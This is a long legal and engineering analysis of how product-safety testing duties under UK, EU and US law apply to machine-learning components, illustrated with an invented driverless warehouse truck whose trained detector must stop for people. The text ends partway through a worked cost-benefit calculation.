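# Applying product-safety testing duties to machine-learning components

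## What a testing duty is and what a trained component is

A testing duty is a legal obligation to test a product. Product-safety law often requires businesses to do this before they supply a product to others, and legislators have imposed testing duties on products as different as babies' cribs and chainsaws. Manufacturers now also sell products with trained components, which are parts, usually software, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Lawmakers designed most testing procedures for manufactured objects. Trained components resemble these objects in some ways but differ greatly in others, and the differences affect what a test can prove.

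The testing duty serves a wider safety duty, which requires the product to be safe. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, contains both duties. Article 10 requires manufacturers to design and build a machine to the regulation's health and safety requirements. A separate paragraph requires them to compile technical documentation, including test reports, and to complete an assessment procedure before sale. Section 6 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 also contains both duties. According to a summary by the workplace regulator HSE, its general obligation of safety includes any testing necessary to ensure compliance. A guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons, last updated in 2018, says manufacturers must test in order to meet the "central duty" of safety.

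A manufacturer can breach either duty without breaching the other. A manufacturer that never tests a guard breaches the testing duty even if the guard is sound. An emergency stop may pass every legally required test and then fail because of a fault that none of those tests could have revealed.

### How the duty works for an ordinary product

A manufacturer that makes many thousands of emergency stops, the red buttons that cut power to a machine, cannot wear each one out to learn how long it lasts. It tests a few specimens hard and sells the rest. Engineers call this a type test. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, keeps an online vocabulary called Electropedia. Electropedia's *type test* (2001) defines the term as a conformity test on one or more items "representative of the production". An older entry for rotating machines,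 Electropedia's *type test* (1996), states the purpose more clearly. The tester works on one or more machines made to a certain design to show that the design itself meets its specifications.

Control of production is then needed to connect the design to the thousands of buttons in the warehouse. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to have procedures that keep a production series in conformity, and to test samples of products already on the market where the risks make this appropriate. Factories also run quick routine checks on finished units. According to the catalogue description of the IEC's *Audio, video and information technology equipment* (2025), a standard for such checks on electronic goods, they are meant to find manufacturing faults and do not replace type testing. A routine check can catch a badly soldered joint but not a bad design, because every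 unit of a bad design passes or fails in the same way.

The result of a type test remains valid until the design changes. When an outside body has certified a type of machine under the EU regulation, the manufacturer must report every modification that may affect conformity, and the body must approve it in an addition to the certificate. Certificates also expire after at most five years. If neither the type nor the state of the art has changed by then, the body renews the certificate without repeating the tests.

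American consumer law follows the same pattern, though it does not cover industrial machines. Under the U.S. Code's *Product certification and labeling*, a manufacturer certifies an ordinary consumer product based on either a test of each product or a reasonable testing programme. For children's products, it must send samples to an accredited outside laboratory, and test again periodically and after any material change. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Material change* (2012) defines a change in design, manufacturing process or the source of parts as material if it could affect compliance. Even a different part from the same supplier can qualify. The manufacturer then needs new samples, new tests and a new certificate. If the change affects only one part, the earlier tests still count for the rest of the product.

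### Who checks the result

Conformity assessment is the procedure a manufacturer uses to show, before sale, that a product meets the legal requirements. The EU's present system dates from 2008, when it adopted a common framework for product laws that covers both in-house and third-party assessment, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS 2026). Decision No 768/2008/EC provides a range of procedures, and each later law selects from them according to the product.

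Two of these procedures matter most here. Under internal production control, also called self-declared conformity, the manufacturer compiles the documentation and declares on its sole responsibility that the product complies. Under EU type-examination, the manufacturer applies to a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess conformity. The notified body studies the documentation, examines a specimen, carries out or commissions tests, and issues a certificate if the type meets the requirements. The manufacturer then declares that the units it produces match the certified type.

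Manufacturers who self-declare compliance must still test their products. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the same technical documentation whether or not anyone outside the company reviews the evidence before the product is sold, and in both cases the manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance by signing the declaration. Makers of emergency stop devices may self-declare because these devices are not on the regulation's list of categories with special procedures. Makers of devices that detect the presence of people may self-declare only if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications (officially recognised technical rules) that cover all the relevant requirements. A notified body (an outside assessor) must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", a term that is not among the 38 defined in Article 3 of the regulation.

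### What product testing takes for granted

Testing a few specimens and trusting the rest is reasonable only if certain things are true of the product. The laws do not set them out as a list, but four assumptions are visible in their wording:

1. Copies are identical, or near enough. American law requires the samples of a children's product to be "identical in all material respects" to what the manufacturer sells. The EU regulation requires a specimen representative of the production.
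2. Behaviour is stable. A button that worked in March works in June, apart from wear, which a tester can speed up on the bench.
3. The manufacturer knows the range of uses. Under the EU regulation a machine has to be safe in its intended use and in conditions that one can reasonably foresee, and the risk assessment begins by fixing those limits.
4. Somebody can inspect the design. The EU documentation contains drawings, circuit diagrams, calculations and the explanations needed to understand them. Authorities can also demand the source code of safety-related software where they need it to check compliance.

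The assumption about inspection, though listed last, is important because no test programme covers every condition of use. Engineers fill the gaps with what they know about how the product works. If a guard stops a heavy fragment, it will stop a lighter one of the same shape and speed, so nobody needs to test the lighter one. The tester looks for the worst case, tests it, and relies on mechanics for everything milder. A tester who could not see how the product worked could not tell which case was the worst.

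### How training makes a component

The example used throughout is an invented driverless truck that carries pallets around a warehouse. It has a camera and a piece of software trained on images, called the detector, which stops the truck when a person is in its path. An encounter is any occasion when a person is in the path and the truck must stop. A miss is an encounter in which the detector fails to stop the truck in time, and the miss rate is the share of encounters that end in a miss. The manufacturer's target is at most 1 miss in 1,000 encounters, an illustrative figure that no law prescribes. Over 10,000 encounters, a detector exactly at the target would miss ten times on average. The target applies to encounters rather than individual pictures, so a detector that overlooks somebody in one video frame and finds them in the next, with room to brake, has not missed.

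To write this detector as rules, a programmer would have to describe what a person looks like to a camera, including someone crouching to read a label, someone half hidden by a stack of boxes, and someone in a dark coat against a dark shelf. Training avoids the need to write these rules. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the IET, a British professional body for engineers, defines machine learning as a process of optimising a model's parameters by computation until its behaviour reflects the data.

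The model is a long formula that turns the numbers in an image into an answer, here "person" or "no person". Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the formula, and an image detector commonly has millions of them. People first collect images and label each one with the right answer. A training program then runs an image through the formula, compares the answer with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for the whole collection, usually many times. Engineers don't choose the value of any individual parameter, and they normally couldn't tell what one was for by looking at it.

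A model overfits when it fits the peculiarities of its training images, and it can then do very well on those images but badly on new ones. The risk is usually said to be greatest when a model has many parameters and few examples to pin them down, whereas the IET guidance attributes overfitting to too much data. The accepted remedy is to keep some of the labelled images out of training and measure the finished model on this test set. The guidance recommends that the test data be sufficiently independent of the training data, and suggests separate development and testing teams to strengthen that independence. Developers can easily lose this independence by adjusting the model after seeing its test score and testing again on the same images, because they have then begun to fit the model to the test.

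After training, the manufacturer can fix the detector's parameters before supplying it, which makes it a frozen model. The alternative is continuing learning, in which the parameters keep changing during use, so that a truck might adjust its own detector to the warehouse where it works. The IET guidance calls the two approaches offline and online learning, and finds online learning inconsistent with conventional standards for functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with control systems that keep machines safe. Those standards require an impact assessment and renewed checks after any change, before the system goes back into operation, and there is no time for these if the detector changes during a shift.

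### Where the component fits the duty and where it does not

In one respect, a frozen model suits the testing duty better than an emergency stop does, because testing one copy is enough to test them all, at least for the model itself. Emergency stop buttons from the same line differ slightly in the spring and the plastic, but every copy of a frozen model is the same file, and a manufacturer can confirm by computer that all the numbers match. Given the same image, the copies produce the same answer, apart from small rounding differences between processors.

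The European Union relied on this kind of reasoning in its July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk AI system before the Act's duties take effect, it may keep selling units of the same type and model without further certification, as long as the design remains unchanged. It is hard to say what counts as an unchanged design for a learned component, because retraining can replace every parameter without changing the program code.

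Although every copy of the model file is identical, cameras vary, installers mount them at slightly different angles, and lenses get dirty. The frozen model does not wear out, but the images that reach it can change. The IET guidance lists seasonal changes in the surroundings and sensor degradation among the causes. A manufacturer who has tested the model on one well-aligned camera therefore knows less about the fleet of trucks than it might expect from identical copies.

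Inspection fits trained components worst. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines source code as the installed software written in a programming language so that it is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". Source code is useful to an authority when the software is written as rules. Suppose the truck used a laser scanner and a rule to stop whenever anything came within a set distance. An examiner could read the rule and work out what would happen with a crouching person or an untested object, provided the scanner picked it up. The detector's source code is also readable, but it describes only the arithmetic. Whether the truck stops for a crouching person depends on the parameters, and the practical way to find out is to test the detector on crouching people.

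The tester also cannot rely on a worst case as the maker of a guard can. Dim light seems harder than bright light, so a detector that works in the dim aisle will probably work in the bright one, but this expectation is based on experience with other detectors, not on any known mechanism in this one. The IET guidance repeats a story, which it calls anecdotal, about a system meant to identify pictures of fish that instead sorted them by the fingers holding the fish. Even if the story is untrue, the difficulty it describes is real. If the held-back photographs also showed anglers holding their catch, the system would have scored well on them, and reading its code would not have revealed that it relied on the fingers.

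Tests therefore have to provide much of the assurance that inspection provides for a guard or a button, but they can't provide all of it. According to the guidance, testing alone is unlikely to demonstrate the failure rates in current functional safety standards, partly because of the number of tests needed for statistical confidence, so additional forms of argument are needed. The Machinery Regulation provides for these to some extent. For autonomous machinery whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical documentation must include, "where appropriate", a description of the system's capabilities and limitations and of the data, development, testing and validation processes behind it. If an examiner learns from this description that the training images included few crouching people, they have good reason to test the system with crouching people.

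## Deciding whether a testing duty covers the component

The warehouse truck is clearly a product, and its maker has to test it. It is less clear whether the testing duty also covers the detector, which is a trained model. The answer matters most when one company trains the model and another builds the truck. In Britain, it is uncertain whether the duty covers software at all. The European Union settled that question by naming software in its Machinery Regulation, and the debate there is about who has to check the maker's tests.

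### Section 6 and the "article for use at work"

Section 6(1) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* places four duties on anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an "article for use at work":

- (a) to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its design and construction make it safe whenever a person at work sets, uses, cleans or maintains it;
- (b) to carry out, or arrange for, the testing and examination necessary to perform duty (a);
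- (c) to give the people who receive it adequate information about its designed or tested use and about the conditions that keep it safe;
- (d) to revise that information, so far as is reasonably practicable, when a serious risk becomes known.

Paragraph (a) is the safety duty and paragraph (b) is the testing duty. "Reasonably practicable" means that a business must reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Paragraph (b) requires only the testing that paragraph (a) makes necessary, and the Act prescribes no test method, number of specimens or pass mark. Section 6(2) also requires designers and manufacturers to do any research necessary to discover risks and to eliminate or minimise them. These duties apply only to people acting in the course of a trade, business or other undertaking, whether for profit or not, so they probably don't cover a hobbyist who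 posts a model online.

Section 53 of the Act defines an article for use at work as any plant designed for people to use or operate at work, even if it has other uses, and any article designed as a component of such plant. Plant includes machinery, equipment and appliances, so it covers the truck. Nobody drives the truck, but warehouse staff assign its jobs and clear its faults, which presumably counts as using or operating it.

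When the truck's maker builds the detector in, the detector is part of the truck's design and construction. The maker must do whatever testing is necessary to make the whole truck safe, whether or not software alone could be an article. A supplier that sells a camera unit with the detector already loaded has its own testing duty, because the unit is a physical component.

The Act is hard to apply when one company trains the model and sends the truck's maker a file. In ordinary English an article is a thing one can pick up. The Act does not define "article" on its own, and its definition of a component only repeats the word ("any article designed for use as a component"). The Act's other category, substances, does not help because it covers solids, liquids, gases and vapours. Sending the file may not count as supply either, because the Act defines "supply" as sale, lease, hire or hire-purchase,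 and software companies usually grant a licence. Even if the model's developer supplies nothing in the Act's sense, it might still owe the duty as a designer, but only if a file can be an article.

### The government's answer of 2018

On 23 May 2018, Lord Stevenson of Balmacara asked the government in writing how far section 6 applies to AI or machine-learning software that controls physical things in the workplace, designs articles for use there, or supports human decisions affecting health and safety. He also asked whether testing regimes existed in each case (HL8200, republished on the website Parallel Parliament). Baroness Buscombe replied for the Department for Work and Pensions on 5 June that section 6 "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software". The section does not specify testing regimes, and the designer, manufacturer, importer or supplier has to develop tests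 sufficient to show that the product is safe.

Baroness Buscombe gave one answer for all three uses. Her answer goes no further than the definition of plant when the software steers a truck, but it goes much further when a program helps a manager plan shifts with no machine attached, and she gave no reasoning for that. She also described the duty as one to ensure safety, without the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", so her answer is not a careful restatement of the Act.

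The answer is also only a minister's interpretation. A judge would start from the word "article", and because breach of section 6 is a criminal offence, the defence would raise any doubt about whether the word includes a file. Courts have disagreed on a similar question under other legislation. Two months before Lord Stevenson's question, the Court of Appeal held in *Computer Associates v Software Incubator* that software supplied by download was not "goods" under the rules on commercial agents. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice took the opposite view in the same dispute, for software that came with a perpetual licence. Neither court was interpreting the 1974 Act, but their disagreement makes it hard to treat the minister's answer as final.

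William Perrin, a trustee of the charity Carnegie UK, worked on Lord Stevenson's question with him, according to Carnegie UK Trust's *Response to Committee on Standards in Public Life Review of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The charity told the committee that the government was "adamant" the Act applied, but that few people it had met understood this. It suggested that the committee ask public bodies for the risk assessments and tests they had commissioned for their AI systems.

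Carnegie UK (2022) raised the issue again with a House of Commons committee that had just questioned an Amazon witness about the company's warehouses. The charity wrote that the Act's application to AI had "languished in obscurity" in the four years since the minister's answer. It proposed asking such companies how far they had tested their warehouse software for safety under section 6 of the Act, whether any software had failed, and how. It also proposed asking how they assessed the risks of rapid software releases for robots working close to people, noting that the witness had twice talked of improving processes "on the fly".

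Neither submission cites an actual test record or a court decision. The Act gives outsiders little help in getting such records. Someone who supplies a chemical for use at work must tell the recipient about the results of any relevant tests. For an article, paragraph (c) requires information about the use for which the supplier tested it, but not about the results. The warehouse operator could therefore learn that the maker had tested the truck for use in indoor aisles without learning how many people the detector missed in those tests.

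### The regulator's position in 2026

The workplace regulator, HSE, has since taken a view close to the minister's. Its current statement on AI describes the 1974 Act as goal-setting law, which sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them, and concludes that the Act applies whatever the technology. HSE also considers the use of AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery part of its job, because it polices the market for such products. It wants AI risk to stop being novel and to be managed like any other risk. HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a trade press article, likewise interprets an earlier version of the statement to mean that AI is not an exceptional category of risk.

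This supports applying section 6 to the truck, but gives little support for applying it to a company that supplies only a file. HSE writes of "the use of AI in the workplace" and does not discuss the meaning of "article" or mention section 6 or the testing duty. It does specify an obligation to carry out a risk assessment, with controls to reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable.

HSE may provide more detail. Its plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on how health and safety regulation applies to AI, a commitment that was not in its version of the statement dated 31 December 2025. A separate project, which HSE announced in *Britain's health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry guidance* (2026), is to produce practical guidance on collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. HSE knows that industry already uses AI in the way the example assumes.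 According to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*, the roughly 250 cases of AI in development or use that HSE reviewed included the control of autonomous vehicles.

### Which list the detector belongs on in the European Union

The European Union's Machinery Regulation avoids the problem with the term "article" by defining a safety component as a "physical or digital component, including software", that fulfils a safety function, is placed on the market separately from the machine, and endangers people if it fails. The machine must also be able to function without it or with an ordinary component in its place. A detector sold as a file can therefore be a safety component. The regulation also applies in Northern Ireland through Annex 2 of the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement for that territory, according to a memorandum by the UK's Department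 for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026).

A camera that recognises people does not always perform a safety function. UNM's *Guide pratique sur la notion d'IA* (2025), by a group of French standards experts, compares two uses. On a construction vehicle, a learned system warns the driver when a person is in the vehicle's path, and the driver decides what to do. UNM treats this as a warning, not a safety function. It adds that drivers may come to rely on the system and pay less attention, so the maker has to redo the risk analysis. On a panel saw, a learned system watches for hands and retracts the blade. UNM classes this system as a safety function, since a failure directly endangers the operator. The warehouse detector is also a safety function, because it stops the truck by itself.

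Part A of Annex I to the regulation lists products that a notified body must assess, while Part B lists those that manufacturers can self-declare under certain conditions. Devices that detect people are in Part B (point 15). Safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" are in Part A (point 5). Point 6 of Part A extends the requirement to systems of the same kind that a manufacturer builds into its own machine, but the notified body then assesses only that system.

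According to a note by the French industry association Symop, the European Parliament and the Council rejected the Commission's label of "high-risk machinery" during negotiations and divided the annex in two, keeping self-certification as an option for Part B.

Coverage then depends on whether a frozen model has "self-evolving behaviour", which the regulation does not define. Some readers think the term covers only models that keep learning, while others think it also covers frozen ones.

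| How the detector reaches the market | If the term covers only continuing learning | If the term also covers frozen models |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, sold separately | Part B, point 15: self-declaration possible if standards cover all relevant requirements | Part A, point 5: notified body |
| Frozen, built in by the truck's maker | On neither list: self-declaration | Part A, point 6: notified body, for the detector system only |
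| Continuing learning, sold either way | Part A: notified body | Part A: notified body |

The difference is greatest for the built-in detector, because driverless warehouse trucks are on neither list. The truck's maker would need either no outside check or one for the part that decides whether to stop, though it has to test in both cases.

### Two readings of "self-evolving behaviour"

Both camps start from recital 55 in the regulation's preamble, which helps interpret the rules but is not binding on its own. In the French text that UNM reproduces, the recital limits third-party assessment of safety software to systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning. It then excludes software that is incapable of learning or evolving "and" is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions.

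Zoder (2026), in *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung EU 2023/1230*, cites this recital for the view that fully trained AI falls outside points 5 and 6. He advises Austria's metal technology industry association and represented Austria in drafting the directive that the regulation replaces. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) reaches the same conclusion in slides for a talk. It treats the two halves of the recital as separate exclusions, one for systems that cannot learn or evolve and one for systems programmed only for certain automated functions. It then adds a third exclusion for fully trained systems.

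That treatment of the recital is open to challenge. The word "and" suggests that software must meet both conditions to be excluded. A frozen detector meets the first, since it can no longer learn, but it is doubtful whether it meets the second, because nobody programmed the rule it uses to recognise a person.

The regulation's main text supports the narrow view better than the recital does. Annex III requires manufacturers to assess hazards that they can foresee, when they put the machine on the market, as "an intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. This makes most sense if the evolution happens after sale. Point 5 also supports the narrow view, because if every product of machine learning were self-evolving, the words "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough without mentioning self-evolving behaviour.

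On the other side, the testing company Intertek (2025) argues that coverage under the regulation depends on a system's capability, not on when the learning took place. It points out that most machine-learning systems in use have fixed parameters, and that their unpredictability comes from having learned their behaviour at all. This is a good argument about risk but weaker evidence of what the law means, since Intertek appeals to "expert interpretations" without naming any. Intertek also sells assurance services for AI, so a broad reading brings it customers. Its shorter piece, *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, claims only that pre-trained models "may" fall under the term.

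UNM's support carries more weight because the contributors to its guide include France's labour ministry, the workplace safety institute INRS and the testing laboratory LNE, along with manufacturers such as Michelin and Schneider Electric. They take "AI" in the regulation to mean an already trained model running in a machine's control system. They describe such programs as generated by an algorithm instead of written by a person, which makes training itself the evolution. However, they go too far in stating that an AI never trains and works at the same time. If that were true, nothing would fall into the category under the narrow reading, but some systems do keep learning while in use.

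The purpose of the lists also favours including frozen models. Under Article 6(7), a category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent potential risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology. Both conditions apply to the frozen detector as much as to one that keeps learning. UNM knew of no AI application in 2025 that could perform a safety function validated by proven methods. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, reported in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that harmonised standards on AI under the regulation were still unavailable in August 2026.

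The wording favors the narrow reading, but the purpose of the lists favors the broad one, so a court could choose either. Manufacturers might at least learn what the authorities expect from the Commission's guide to the regulation, but the relevant chapter is late. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by a company that sells compliance software, gives the history. The editorial group first met in January 2025, with a subgroup for AI-based safety functions. In April 2026 the Commission's expert group on machinery decided that the guide should concentrate on cybersecurity and AI. Four chapters, on cybersecurity, seating and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines, came out in October, and the expert group endorsed them on 5 November. In October the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions.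 The guide will not be legally binding even when it is complete.

A cautious maker of a frozen detector would go to a notified body anyway. If the maker declares conformity itself and a national authority takes the broad view, the authority can demand corrections and have the product withdrawn if the maker does not comply. But in June 2026 Zoder reported a lack of guides and testing bodies, and calls to postpone the procedures for points 5 and 6 by at least 24 months. The EU's July 2026 amendments do not include this postponement, so the procedures apply with the rest of the regulation from 20 January 2027.

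### How machinery left the AI Act's direct requirements

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. For products under the laws in Section A, the Act's requirements for "high-risk" AI apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the product law has to supply the other requirements.

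The Commission must now add the missing requirements to the Machinery Regulation by a delegated act, a law it makes under powers from the European Parliament and the Council, either of which can object. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Machinery Regulation has AI standards of its own, high-risk AI that complies with standards written for the AI Act is presumed to conform to the corresponding machinery requirements, under the amending text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

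During the negotiations, VDMA, the association of German machinery makers, called for an end to "burdensome double regulation". It argued that the law already regulated machine safety strictly, including the use of AI, and that simplification need not create loopholes. According to EUROGIP, a manufacturer will not, in principle, have to assess its safety component under the AI Act and then also assess the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation.

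It is unclear how much duplication there was to remove. VDMA's statement does not identify a requirement that manufacturers would have had to meet twice. The European Union's explanation is mixed. Recital 42 of the Omnibus says that applying both laws to machinery "might lead to overlaps", while recital 37 describes the AI Act as complementing the product laws "without duplicating them" and lists ways for companies to combine the paperwork.

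The European Trade Union Confederation makes the second point in its case against the change, published by Social Europe. In its example, a forklift's AI system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The emergency brake never engages, and the driver stops just in time. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The confederation argues that the change replaces clear, directly applicable requirements for machinery with rules nobody has written yet. Until those rules exist, standards can only partly fill the gap, because they can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

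The uncertainty about content is real, but the complaint about a two-year gap is weaker. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028, so machinery makers would not have had to meet them earlier if machinery had stayed in Section A. The confederation also goes too far in writing that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The regulation requires autonomous control systems with self-evolving behaviour to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Those records would have helped after the forklift incident. However, only a national authority can demand the data, and the requirement does not cover a frozen model if the narrow reading is right.

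The disputed term could also decide whether the new rules on training data and accuracy apply to a component. The delegated act will cover only AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, which, the confederation explains, means a safety component in a product that has to undergo third-party assessment. If a frozen detector built into a truck is not "self-evolving", the Machinery Regulation requires no third-party assessment of it, so the new rules may not apply.

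The unions fear a further narrowing of "safety component", which could leave AI-supported braking outside the high-risk class. The Omnibus has already rewritten that definition for the AI Act. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, and the recitals exclude systems meant solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance. A camera-based detector whose declared purpose is to stop the truck when it detects people clearly meets the definition. But the provider declares the purpose, and could sell the same detector as an aid to smoother driving. The definition should still cover it in that case, because it also includes any component whose failure endangers people.

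### American rulings on software as a product

American courts have considered whether software is a product mainly in lawsuits over harm that has already happened. Their rulings therefore decide who can claim compensation and do not impose a duty to test before sale. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a risk-scoring tool used in New Jersey bail decisions was not a product under the state's liability law because it was not distributed commercially and was neither tangible property nor anything similar. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression in its conversations.

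On that reasoning, a court could well treat a faulty detector as a product, since a complaint that it failed to detect someone does not concern ideas or expression. A worker injured by the truck may not need this argument, because the truck is a tangible product and the detector is part of it. The argument would matter in a claim against a separate company that supplied only the model.

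## Deciding what counts as necessary testing

A maker that must test its detector must also decide how much testing is enough. Section 6 of Britain's 1974 Act requires such testing "as may be necessary" but does not specify an amount. For a trained model, the phrase could mean passing a fixed protocol, showing a miss rate below a limit, testing until further tests are not worth their cost, following state-of-the-art practice, or showing that the model is no worse than what it replaces. These standards require different amounts of testing, and a detector can meet one but fail another.

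### The wording of section 6

The testing duty in section 6(1)(b) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* goes no further than the safety duty in paragraph (a), which applies only "so far as is reasonably practicable". A test helps the maker decide whether to take a measure that would make the truck safer, such as retraining the detector, adding a laser scanner or lowering the truck's top speed. A test is therefore necessary if, without it, the maker could not know whether it had taken every reasonably practicable measure. If no result could lead the maker to change anything, paragraph (b) does not require the test.

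It is less clear whether the cost of the test itself counts. The more natural reading is that it does, because finding out whether the detector needs a safety measure is part of the trouble of taking that measure. But paragraph (b) does not repeat the words "reasonably practicable", so a strict reader could argue that a necessary test remains necessary whatever it costs.

Testing measures what the maker has already thought to check, such as how often the truck stops for a person walking across an aisle. The duty of research in subsection (2) extends to looking for risks that nobody has thought of yet. For the detector, this might mean watching how people in warehouses dress, carry things and bend down, and looking for combinations it handles badly. The words "so far as is reasonably practicable" also appear in this subsection, but apply only to eliminating or minimising the risks, not to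 discovering them.

Subsection (10) disregards a danger if the case in which it would arise "could not reasonably be foreseen". Makers of trained models often cannot predict which people a detector will overlook, but the subsection does not cover an unpredictable failure in a foreseeable case. Suppose the detector overlooks a person in a silver rain cape who is standing in front of a pallet wrapped in silver film. Nobody could have predicted that failure from the design, but anyone who knows warehouses could have predicted that people in rain capes would walk past wrapped pallets. On this reading, subsection (10) would not help the maker. The maker's argument for relying on it would be even weaker if the maker had skipped the research that subsection (2) requires.

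### Edwards and gross disproportion

The usual meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every "travelling road", a passage in the mine. According to a case summary, CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner in breach could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the breach. Lord Justice Asquith said this meant weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability if there is "a gross disproportion between them" and the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

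An owner may have to take a precaution even if it costs more than the harm it prevents. HSE calls this a bias on the side of safety and believes the bias should grow with the risk. HSE does not consider whether a particular firm can afford the measure.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies the test by dividing the cost of a measure by the money value of the harm it would prevent. If the result is greater than a "disproportion factor", for which HSE has no formula, the firm need not take the measure. In HSE's example, a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Removing that risk for 25 years is worth about £9,300. With a disproportion factor of 10, it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £93,000.

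Edwards's authority is open to some doubt. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, from a trade magazine, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the 1974 Act. SHP also reports that Lord Mance criticised the gross disproportion test in his lead judgment in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a Supreme Court case about factory noise. The two dissenting judges kept the test, according to Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit*. But Baker concerned the Factories Act 1961, and HSE still uses the test. The disagreement matters here because another round of testing can cost more than it is worth without the cost being grossly disproportionate.

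### Passing a fixed protocol

A protocol is a written list of tests, each with a pass mark. Driverless trucks already have an international standard, ISO 3691-4. Its current edition, ISO (2023), specifies safety requirements and how to verify them. The previous edition, ISO (2020), has a clause on detecting people in the truck's path. A simple protocol for the detector might require the truck to drive towards a dummy at each of 20 marked positions and stop every time.

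The attraction is that the maker knows before it starts what it has to do to finish. For a laser scanner, the result is also good evidence, because a scanner that detects a thin dummy at knee height should also detect a leg there.

No such inference holds for a learned detector. It might stop the truck at all 20 positions because its training images included that dummy, and then miss people in dark coats. A detector that reliably stopped the truck for people could also fail the protocol if a plain grey cylinder represented a leg, because it had learned what people look like and might ignore the cylinder. Section 6 requires the testing necessary to make this particular truck safe, so passing a general protocol cannot be enough by itself.

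### Showing a miss rate below a limit

A limit on the miss rate is closer to what matters, which is how often the truck fails to stop for people. The AI Act takes this approach for high-risk AI. As amended in July 2026, it requires providers to test a system before sale "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose (European Commission, *Article 9*). For the detector, the metric could be the miss rate and the threshold 1 miss in 1,000 encounters, with 95 per cent confidence. To show that, the maker would need about 3,000 encounters without a miss.

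The words "prior defined" matter because a maker that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that the detector passes. But Article 9 gives no values. It requires a remaining risk that "is judged to be acceptable" without specifying who decides. A maker could choose 1 miss in 100 and test honestly against it. An authority could object that this does not suit the purpose of stopping a truck, but it would have no official figure to cite.

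A technical standard might eventually help. In April 2026 the draft standard for Article 9, prEN 18228, was still a confidential working document, and the standards bodies aimed to finish it in the last quarter of the year (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*). Article 9 no longer applies directly to machinery, but the same problem will return when the Commission carries the article's requirements over into the Machinery Regulation.

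Industrial standards also limit failure rates, but they may cover a different kind of failure. TÜV Rheinland (2021) lists "PL d", a grade for how reliably a control system performs its safety function, for the equipment that detects people in a driverless truck's path. The grade mainly measures faults in the equipment, whereas a learned detector can overlook somebody when every part is working as designed.

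A detector can meet a limit on the miss rate and still be unsafe. Suppose a truck's detector misses 10 people in 10,000 test encounters, which just meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. If only 20 of those encounters involved somebody crouching, and all 10 misses were among them, the truck fails to stop for half the people who crouch in its path.

A safe detector can fail a test through bad luck. One that misses 1 person in 2,000 on average, half the permitted rate, has a 78 per cent chance of at least one miss in 3,000 encounters, so it would usually fail a test that allows no misses. The maker could run more tests to find out whether the failure was bad luck, but would again have to decide when to stop.

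### Testing until more tests are not worth their cost

Edwards suggests that testing can stop when the cost of another test is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. HSE uses cost-benefit analysis for other safety measures, and The 61508 Association's *ALARP Guidance* (2019), industry guidance for engineers who work on safety controls, has a section on it. The cost of a test is fairly easy to estimate. Its benefit depends on how likely the result is to change the decision to release the detector.

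All the figures in this calculation are invented, except HSE's value for an injury:

- Another 1,000 test encounters cost £20,000. A single miss would delay release until the maker had retrained the detector.
- The maker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the detector has a flaw that makes it miss 1 person in 500, twice the target rate. Otherwise the detector is sound, and for simplicity a sound detector never misses.
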